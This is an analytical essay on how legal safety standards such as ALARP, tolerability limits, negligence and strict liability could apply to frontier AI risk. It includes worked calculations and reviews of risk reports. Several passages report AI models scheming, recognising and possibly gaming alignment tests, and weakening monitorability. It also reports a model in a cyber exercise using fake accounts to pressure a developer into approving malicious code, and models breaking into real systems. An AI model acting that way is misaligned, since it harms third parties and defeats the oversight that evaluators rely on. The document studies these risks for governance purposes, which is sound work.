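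The limit of one in ten million comes from the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. It is 100 times stricter than HSE's criterion for major industrial sites, which works out at one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 1,000 people.

No developer could show by testing alone that it had met such a limit. If each trial has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, and statisticians often treat any higher value of p as ruled out. To rule out a yearly risk above one in ten million, the developer would need

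n = 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million

years without an attack. Instead it has to estimate how often people will try, how often the safeguards will fail and how often an attacker will then succeed, and multiply the results. A critic can challenge each of those estimates.

The limit also affects how much the ALARP half of the claim requires. Suppose the developer estimates a one in 20 million chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and values preventing each death at $10 million. The expected harm is $500 a year. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $250 a year, so even with a gross disproportion factor of ten, the developer could refuse to spend more than $2,500 a year on it. If the chance were one in 200,000, which is still within HSE's criterion, that maximum would be $250,000 a year. An engineered epidemic might kill a million people, which would make all these dollar amounts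 1,000 times larger.

A claim of reasonable care does not fit easily into a safety case. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must ultimately be about outcomes, and they give testing with state-of-the-art techniques as an example of a mere process. A developer can take reasonable care and still end up with a dangerous model. It could also fail to prove its care even if the model is harmless, perhaps because it lost its records.

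Under a benefit-risk test, people will disagree about which benefits count. If users can already get nearly the same help from another model, a new release adds only a small benefit, although it may create an entirely new danger.

### The arguments that developers use

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a set of arguments for AI safety cases, arranged by how dangerous the model is. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. For the most capable models, the developer might rely on the judgement of another AI that it has shown to be trustworthy. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) noted that such arguments were at an early stage and that nobody had independently scrutinised them.

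An inability argument comes closest to supporting an absolute claim. A model that knew no biology could hardly help anyone make a biological weapon. An inability argument also makes the ALARP claim easy to support, because further safeguards would reduce the risk by almost nothing. But developers usually infer inability from failed attempts to elicit the dangerous behaviour. One published safety case template for cyberattack risk includes the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the template for placing evidence directly under this claim, with no argument to connect the two. Failed attempts to elicit the behaviour can show that a risk is probably small, but "no risk" is a much stronger claim.

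A model may also later gain a capability it lacks when the safety case is written. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the developer allows for one year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, plus some further training, and must write a new safety case once users or developers go beyond that. A developer can make an ALARP claim for a limited period, but under an absolute duty it would have to predict every later improvement.

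Arguments from safeguards suit ALARP best, because the developer can estimate the cost and effect of each safeguard. They almost never support an absolute claim. Suppose a filter alone would stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and human reviewers alone would catch 90 percent. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past both. But a request disguised well enough to fool the filter will often fool the reviewers too, so the true figure could be close to one in 100.

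Safeguards can also fail without the developer noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse and raised its rating of that risk. A regulator using the earlier rating would have relied on protection that was partly missing.

A developer needs the argument from trust when a model is capable enough to get around its safeguards. Most of the evidence comes from observing the model's behavior. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that reduced the measured rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. This is good evidence for an ALARP claim because it shows that a practicable measure works and roughly how well. It also disproves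 an absolute claim, because some scheming remained.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest public equivalent to a frontier safety case. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned actions (those that go against the developer's intentions) contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

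Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment, most of them about probability or expected harm. For example, Anthropic says that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic does not claim in any of the eight that catastrophe is impossible or that it has adopted every reasonably practicable safeguard.

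METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

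The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. A regulator would worry more about these conditions if the review had been favourable throughout.

A safety case that relies mainly on models lacking certain abilities weakens with every more capable model. In November, METR looked at a related danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests for this ability no longer help much, because models score near the top of them. Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's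 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

Models also increasingly suspect when they are being tested, which weakens the evidence for trusting them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96 percent of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make monitoring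 possible are weakening faster than the institute expected.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and their tests would expose 90 percent of such models. A safe model always passes. If this model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1 percent

But if a dangerous model always recognises the tests and behaves well during them, it always passes too, and the chance stays at 10 percent. AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 was such a model, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In the other 4 percent of cases, the model may have suspected nothing, or suspected a test without writing it down.

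AISI had already seen an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, misbehave on the open internet. It had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Even if the model had stayed within the exercise in all 43 runs, that would have shown only that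 its failure rate was probably below about 7 percent.

Past failures can be hard to find as well. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, that found nothing else as serious. The second search is much better evidence, although it relied partly on Claude to review the transcripts.

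### The same evidence under different standards

No developer could make an absolute claim about a frontier model on this evidence. Such a claim would guarantee that the model will always behave as intended, and AISI writes that developers "cannot yet guarantee" this. A regulator that enforced an absolute duty literally would have to refuse every release, even of models that METR thinks pose little danger.

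Weak evidence about trust makes it hard to establish one half of an ALARP claim, that risk is below a numerical limit, especially one as strict as one in ten million. But the same evidence helps a regulator decide the other half, which is whether further safeguards are reasonably practicable. For example, AISI used to give models internet access as standard in its hacking tests but has stopped. Anyone running such a test with open internet access would now have to explain why restricting it was not reasonably practicable. Similarly, METR's doubts about monitoring point to something Anthropic could improve, even if nobody can calculate the risk.

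METR's findings also show how much the burden of proof matters. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low but did not think Anthropic had shown this confidently. Their review would help Anthropic if a regulator had to prove that the models were dangerous, but it could be a reason to make Anthropic wait if the company had to satisfy a licensing body first.

This evidence doesn't need to be as strong under a benefit-risk test. A best guess that the risk is low may be enough if the expected benefits are large, even if the guess is poorly supported. Under a reasonable care standard, a court would probably give Anthropic credit for commissioning outside reviews, but it could also ask what the company did after METR called its methods inadequate.

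### The case for provable safety

Some researchers have argued that developers could support absolute claims if they stopped relying on tests. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed, in *Provably safe systems*, that powerful AI should come with a mathematical proof that it meets its safety requirements. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others developed the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts:

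- a specification that states precisely which outcomes count as safe
- a mathematical model of how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

An absolute safety claim must hold for every possible input, and a proof can cover them all, including those that no tester would think of. A proof also avoids the risk that a model will recognise a test and mislead its examiners, because a small program checks each step of the proof. The developer could therefore let an AI it distrusts write the proof.

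The objection that such proofs take experts years has become much weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof ran to about 15,000 pages. Its agents took 24 days, and the work exposed errors in the published proof, most of them minor. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks, partly because of long-standing concerns about their practicality even for modest software. Those concerns now look dated as far as labour is concerned.

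Their concern about complexity is harder to answer, because someone must first write down what to prove. Mathematicians had an exact statement of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before anyone proved it. Nobody has an exact statement of "this model will not help anyone start an epidemic", which would have to describe viruses, laboratories and human intentions. A developer might prove that a filter blocks every genetic sequence on an official list of dangerous ones, but not that the list is complete or that nobody could combine several harmless answers into a harmful plan.

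A proof also depends on its assumptions. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the system and connected it. A flawless proof that the simulation was secure would probably have assumed there was no connection, so it would have been useless. Engineers could add the network settings to the specification, but they would still have to think of each assumption beforehand.

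Dalrymple and colleagues allowed for guarantees that put an upper bound on the probability of harm, rather than insisting on certainty. A proven bound would be excellent evidence that a system meets a tolerability limit, provided the model of the world used in the proof was accurate. Absolute claims are most realistic for small parts of a system. For instance, a developer could plausibly prove that its software always carries out a shutdown command, but not that the hardware will never fail.

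### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the method behind it. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model, and in effect they argue only that testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test engines, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of design decisions made before testing.

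Testing a finished model may help show that its risk is below a limit, but it cannot show that the developer took every reasonably practicable step, as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires. Perhaps the developer could have cheaply removed dangerous biology material from the training data, or chosen a design whose reasoning is easier to read. A regulator needs a record of decisions to reject such options in order to judge whether they were justified.

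But the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers understand why a turbine blade holds together, so a record of careful design is strong evidence that it will. Developers understand neural networks much less well, so a complete record of careful decisions may show reasonable care but provide little evidence about whether the model is safe.

Feakins and colleagues accept that some risk always remains, and they recommend ALARP for deciding when to stop reducing it. Yet the top claim in their own example is "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact". They probably mean that the dangers have been controlled as thoroughly as possible, but a court could read the same sentence in a statute as an absolute duty. They also note that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, and suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. ALARP alone does not, because no finite cost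 is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss.

Habli and colleagues choose more cautious wording. The top claim for an AI system in their BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument is that it is "sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". For a general-purpose model, the claim is that its capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes", and the developer must define which outcomes are unacceptable. They are stricter about models that hide their behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, and want developers to ensure, with high confidence, that models do not do this at all, whatever their use.

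The standards can treat the same result very differently. In one example, researchers trained an AI to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended a sudden large change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians. After the researchers changed the training, the figure fell to 8 percent. The system would still fail an absolute duty to avoid such changes. Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard, the developer would have to show that it could not reduce the figure further at reasonable cost, perhaps by adding an alarm. Under a benefit-risk test, even the first version could pass if it saved enough lives in other ways.

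The BIG argument's ethical section also includes a claim that no group bears risk without getting any benefit. The July FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test has no such condition.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cite the review that followed the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Frontier AI also lacks the established standards from which carmakers and nuclear operators derive detailed safety requirements. So an AI developer, unlike most British employers, could not satisfy ALARP just by following accepted good practice. It would have to argue for many of its choices from scratch, and a regulator would have little to measure them against.

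## Whether a reasonableness test can handle catastrophic and uncertain risk

Catastrophic AI risk is probably the hardest case for a reasonableness test. Courts and regulators developed ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") for falling rock, pipelines and chemical plants, where engineers can usually estimate how often something fails and how many people it could hurt. Nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes, and some of the people who build the models think such a catastrophe could kill everybody.

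### Unknown probabilities

The gross disproportion calculation needs a probability. Suppose a cyberattack using an AI model would do $10 billion of damage, and the regulator applies a disproportion factor of 10. If the chance of the attack is one in 1,000 a year, the most a developer must spend each year on removing the risk is

10 × 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $100 million

If the chance is one in a million, the maximum is

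10 × 1/1,000,000 × $10 billion = $100,000

A developer could run a large security team for $100 million but might not be able to hire one good engineer for $100,000. The developer also has an obvious reason to prefer the lower probability.

Experts differ widely on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists guesses of 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent, but says that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

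Engineers in other industries avoid guessing how likely an accident is by breaking it into smaller failures. In 1975 the American nuclear regulator estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by assigning a probability to each component failure and combining them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain that this method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose model. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining scenarios with numerical estimates, raises an earlier obstacle by asking what a biological weapon designed with AI would look like, since nobody can estimate the frequency of an event they cannot describe.

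A regulator can sometimes decide without knowing the probability. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would prevent the $10 billion attack. The developer must adopt it if the chance of the attack is at least

$5 million ÷ (10 × $10 billion) = 1 in 20,000

Even if experts disagree widely, with estimates from one in 100 to one in 5,000, the developer must buy the safeguard on any of those estimates. The method fails when some estimates are above one in 20,000 and others are below it.

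Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies a policy of precaution when evidence or a plausible theory gives good reason to expect serious harm, but the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary assessment. Officials then construct credible scenarios and make assumptions about their likelihood and consequences. For example, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer, and control it strictly. They do not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although they give some weight to a thorough search that keeps finding nothing.

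Precaution leaves much of the dispute unresolved, because somebody still has to choose the scenario. An attack that costs $1 trillion justifies 100 times as much spending as one that costs $10 billion. Precaution also does little about dangers nobody has thought of. For those, HSE recommends consulting people from many disciplines and working openly, so that outsiders can notice what officials missed.

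### Losses without an upper limit

Feakins and colleagues noted that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite. If it is treated as infinite, a cost-benefit calculation gives two opposite results. It justifies spending any amount to eliminate the risk, however small the chance of catastrophe. But it cannot justify spending anything on a safeguard that cuts the chance from 1 percent to 0.001 percent, because the expected loss is still infinite.

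Putting a finite value on extinction helps only slightly. At $10 million for each of 8 billion people, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Eliminating a one-in-a-million annual chance of it would be worth $80 billion a year, and a factor of 10 would raise the required spending to $800 billion, which no AI developer could pay. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and it relies on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk, which is poor evidence of how they value humanity's survival.

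Most incidents that American frontier AI laws cover are much smaller than extinction, so this objection does not apply to them. Even for extinction, a regulator can compare safeguards without putting a dollar value on the loss. If two safeguards cost $10 million each, and one halves the chance of extinction while the other cuts it by a tenth, the developer should start with the first. This comparison ranks the safeguards, but it does not determine when the developer may stop adding safeguards.

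Negligence and benefit-risk tests have the same difficulty, since they also multiply probability by loss. HSE avoids it by not weighing the most extreme cases, accepting that society may regard some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, this would prohibit any activity with the slightest chance of ending humanity, which amounts to an absolute duty. For companies to be able to comply, the regulator has to specify the highest probability it will accept.

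### Missing good practice

Most British employers satisfy ALARP by following good practice, but frontier AI has little good practice to follow. Copying other laboratories is a poor substitute, because developers often judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they choose different baselines, including their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each model is 10 percent riskier than the last, and everybody accepts that increase, the risk nearly doubles after seven models even though nobody approved a doubling.

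The lack of good practice makes ALARP harder to apply, but regulators have dealt with this before. For new hazards, HSE officials look for practices they can borrow from comparable hazards, and otherwise assess the possible safeguards themselves. Legislators can also write good practice into law. British regulations from 2000 required people working with genetically modified micro-organisms to apply 14 accepted principles of safety and hygiene, and to keep up with new scientific knowledge.

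An AI regulator could likewise start with isolated test environments, access controls and incident reporting, which computer security specialists already understand. It would have much less established practice to draw on for a model that deceives its testers.

### Technology that no safeguard makes safe enough

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen think ALARP may be both too strict and too lax for immature technology such as driverless cars. It can be too strict because a company must keep adding practicable safeguards even after the risk has stopped being unreasonable. It can be too lax because there may be no practicable way to reduce the risk to a level people would accept.

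Driverless cars show how this can happen. A car on public roads may meet many kinds of hazard, each very rare. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, all equally common, and engineers fix one every week. After a year of fixes, all of them practicable, they have removed only about half a percent of the danger.

The criticism that ALARP is too lax is convincing when ALARP is used alone, but adding a tolerability limit addresses it. HSE says it will consider a ban where a risk is so high, and so hard to control, that nobody could be confident any reasonable measure would work, or where the public rejects a risk that experts think they can manage. One of Britain's few such bans, on certain lead glazes in pottery, caused relatively little disruption because manufacturers had already developed glazes that released less lead, but frontier models have no comparable substitute.

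A limit can also have exceptions. HSE lets an activity in the unacceptable band continue if there are exceptional reasons, such as when emergency crews are saving lives. An American military safety standard that Koopman and Widen describe goes further by defining acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept. Officials who regard AI as vital to national defence might use similar reasoning to excuse a developer from any limit.

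### Applying the 50-death criterion to AI

HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people is one in 5,000 a year. The American definition of catastrophic risk happens to use nearly the same death toll. If HSE's limit applied to AI, a developer would have to keep the chance that its models materially contribute to that many deaths at or below 0.02 percent a year, or withdraw the models, however useful they were.

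This limit would be demanding for one company but fairly loose for the industry. If ten developers were each exactly at the limit and their risks were independent, the combined chance would be about one in 500 a year, or 4 percent over 20 years.

Legislators would also have to decide what unit should replace the industrial site when the criterion is applied to AI. If each model counted separately, a company could double the risk it was allowed by releasing two models instead of one. HSE's criterion also covers fewer kinds of harm than the American definition. A cyberattack that cost $2 billion and injured nobody would be a catastrophe under the statutes, but HSE's criterion gives no acceptable frequency for it.

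Proving compliance would be very hard. A developer relying on experience alone would need about 15,000 years without an incident, by the same statistical rule used for the much stricter limit in the biology example. It would have to multiply estimates instead, and their errors would multiply too. If it used three estimates that could each be ten times too low, the true risk could be as much as 1,000 times the calculated one, so the developer would need a calculated risk of no more than one in 5 million to be confident of meeting the limit.

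A regulator might find it easier to show that a developer had exceeded the limit. If testers could repeatedly get past a model's safeguards and obtain decisive help with a pathogen, a claimed risk below one in 5,000 would be hard to believe. General pessimism about AI would be weaker evidence. Amodei's lower guess of 10 percent, spread evenly over 30 years, comes to about one in 285 a year for an outcome far worse than 50 deaths, but no court could treat a guess about AI as a whole as a measurement of one company's models.

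### Proposed risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends a way for companies to apply a risk limit when nobody can measure the risk directly. They should first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which model capabilities would push the risk above that level. When deciding whether to release a model, they should rely mainly on tests of those capabilities.

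Suppose the limit is one in 5,000 a year, two groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack, and one attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards. The highest acceptable chance that the model then enables a successful attack is

(1/5,000) ÷ (2 × 1/100) = 1 in 100

The developer would require stronger safeguards for any model that seemed likely to exceed this limit. If 20 groups tried each year instead of two, the limit would fall to one in 1,000. The estimates are still unreliable, but anyone can see which ones the decision depends on.

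Koessler and colleagues think a risk limit set in advance would make it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it faces is acceptable, but would also give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates. They therefore want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

Few numbers have appeared since. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of a 10 percent limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The example illustrates a format and is not a recommended limit, but it is 500 times HSE's figure for an accident that kills 50 people. The paper contrasts AI with aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

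The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested a much stricter limit for extinction. In a press interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he took one in ten million a year as the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown. Extinction is far worse, so he thought its acceptable chance must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He added that AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about one in 1,000 a year.

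| Source | Harm | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| HSE | 50 or more deaths from one industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Buhl and colleagues' sketch | 1,000 or more deaths | Below 1 in 10 million a year |
| *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, example | Damage to critical infrastructure | 1 in 10 a year |
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, presumably a year |

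The nuclear risk figure that Russell starts from is uncertain. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports Russell's argument with a figure of one in a million a year, rather than one in 10 million. But Russell's limit for extinction is not extreme by industrial standards. HSE's guidance for chemical sites lowers the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. Extended to 8 billion deaths, which HSE never intended, that rule would give a limit of about one in 800 billion a year.

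Other proposals offer guidance on how to set a limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) provides principles and case studies for companies and governments. Companies have been slow to commit to a limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework described dangerous capabilities without stating how much risk the company would accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more broadly that AI safety frameworks do not adequately answer "How safe is safe enough?"

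### The case for prohibition until safety is shown

If nobody can show that the risk is below a limit, legislators could forbid the technology until somebody can. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for such a ban and has more than 71,000 signatures. The ban would cover the development of AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It would last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

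The signatories of a statement against building superintelligence include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent in agreement and 5 percent in favour of the status quo.

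The proposal is less strict than an absolute duty, because developers could eventually satisfy it. It resembles the rule for a new oil platform, except that developers would have to convince scientists and the public as well as a regulator. The statement does not specify how much risk "safely" allows. Russell, who signed it, would accept a very small chance of extinction, so lifting the ban would still require deciding how much risk is tolerable.

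The best argument for prohibition is that some mistakes are irreversible. Britain reformed offshore safety after the Piper Alpha disaster, but human extinction would leave nobody to make reforms. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Prohibition also puts the burden of uncertainty on the companies that want to build the technology, which is fair if the people it endangers have not agreed to the risk.

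*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in the United States and Britain. Senator Sanders proposed the American bill with Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), pause the development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules exist.

Some critics object mainly to how far the bill goes. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and would consider a pause of several years, but rejects a "permanent, unilateral ban". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. If so, the bill would ban products people already rely on as well as future ones.

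### Benefits forgone and rivals who continue

A ban also costs lives if advanced AI would have saved them. Suppose it would save a million people a year through better medicine, and a ban delays it by ten years. The delay costs 10 million lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion, so the delay saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

10 million ÷ 8 billion = 1 in 800

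If the chance is near Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, even a slightly useful delay passes this test, but no delay of that length can pass if the chance is one in 100,000. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore as much a problem for arguments for a ban as it is for ALARP. A permanent ban is harder to justify than a delay because the lost benefits keep accumulating.

Supporters reply that a ban on superintelligence need not sacrifice most of the benefits. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* distinguishes superintelligence from AI tools, which it says could still help solve major problems. Nobody yet knows whether such tools can do the same medical research as superintelligence, so it is unclear how much medicine would lose under a ban.

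Slowing AI development is a possible compromise. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments connected with a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has since proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Safety experts warned that his plan would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

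Rivals are a problem for both a slowdown and a ban. Axios points out that companies in China and elsewhere in the United States are also building powerful models, some free to download. A federal ban would bind the American companies, but a less careful foreign developer might then take the lead, which could put the world in more danger. Sanders has called for a global pause, which would avoid this if other governments joined and inspectors could detect cheating. Every government has some reason to join, since its own citizens would also die in a global catastrophe.

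A developer could not easily use this argument under ALARP, because an operator ordinarily does not have to consider risks outside its control. Legislators must consider those risks, including downloaded models that no order can recall. HSE recognises that banning a widespread hazard does not fully solve the problem, as with the asbestos still in old buildings.

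## How each standard changes what developers do

A safety standard protects people only if it changes what companies do. An invented example shows which safeguards a developer would buy under each standard if it knew all the figures and cared only about money. Suppose a model has a 10 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 billion. The developer can add three safeguards, each on top of the ones before it.

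| Safeguard | Added cost per year | Chance of catastrophe per year | Expected loss per year | Added cost per dollar of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 in 10,000 | $10 million | – |
| A: filter for dangerous requests | $2 million | 5 in 10,000 | $5 million | $0.40 |
| B: staff who review suspicious accounts | $4 million | 3 in 10,000 | $3 million | $2 |
| C: identity checks on every user | $30 million | 2 in 10,000 | $2 million | $30 |

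### What the developer buys

Suppose a developer is considering three safety measures. Measure A costs $2 million and prevents an expected $5 million of harm, B costs $4 million and prevents an expected $2 million, and C costs more than ten times the harm it is expected to prevent. Negligence law requires only A, because B and C cost more than the harm they prevent. ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", can require a developer to spend more than the expected harm, up to a multiple called the disproportion factor. The developer would have to spend up to $6 million on B if the factor is three, or up to $20 million if it is ten. It must therefore adopt B under either factor, but it may refuse C.

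If the law set a tolerability limit of one in 5,000 (2 in 10,000), the figure HSE uses for industrial accidents that kill 50 people, the developer would need all three safeguards, however poor value C is. Even with all three, the developer would breach an absolute duty, because some danger would remain.

Strict liability requires nothing in advance, but a developer that must pay for all the harm it causes will look for the lowest total of safeguard costs and expected damages:

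- no safeguards: $0 + $10 million = $10 million
- A: $2 million + $5 million = $7 million
- A and B: $6 million + $3 million = $9 million
- all three: $36 million + $2 million = $38 million

The developer buys safeguard A and no others. If it has only $2 billion, however, it can pay at most a fifth of the damage. Its total expected cost is then $2 million with no safeguards and $3 million with A, so it buys none.

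| Standard | Safeguards | Cost per year | Remaining chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-risk test, model worth $50 million a year | None | $0 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Strict liability, developer can pay only $2 billion | None | $0 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | A | $2 million | 5 in 10,000 |
| Negligence | A | $2 million | 5 in 10,000 |
| ALARP, factor of 3 or 10 | A and B | $6 million | 3 in 10,000 |
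| Limit of one in 5,000 | A, B and C | $36 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Absolute duty | All three are not enough | – | Zero required |

If the figures are right, society also does best with A alone, and ALARP wastes $2 million a year by making the developer buy B. But B is worth its cost if the true risk is at least twice the estimate, and an error that large would not be surprising for a danger nobody can measure well.

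### Why negligence and strict liability lead to the same safeguard

The economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the theory behind these results. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls spending on care x, the probability of an accident p(x) and the harm h. The best level of care, x*, is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, the company pays both parts of this sum, so it chooses x* to minimize its own costs. Under negligence, if a court sets the required level of care at x*, the company can either spend x* and owe nothing after an accident, or spend less and pay for the harm. Spending x* is cheaper, so in the example the developer spends $2 million on A to avoid expected damages of $10 million.

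Once the developer has bought A, an expected loss of $5 million a year remains, which victims bear under negligence and the developer bears under strict liability.

Under strict liability, a judge must know how much harm the company caused. Under negligence, the judge must also determine the best level of care and what the company actually did. A company therefore has little reason under negligence to take a precaution that no court can observe. Shavell (2018) gives the example of texting while driving. Drivers might avoid it if they always had to pay for the accidents they caused, but under negligence they may expect that nobody could prove they were texting. Similarly, a developer's records can show that it had a monitoring team, but can't easily show how attentively the team read the warnings.

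### How many dangerous models a company releases

A company also decides how much of a dangerous activity to undertake. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create to reduce accident losses, and separates the level of activity from the level of care. Under negligence, a company that takes due care ignores the harm that remains, so it does too much of the activity.

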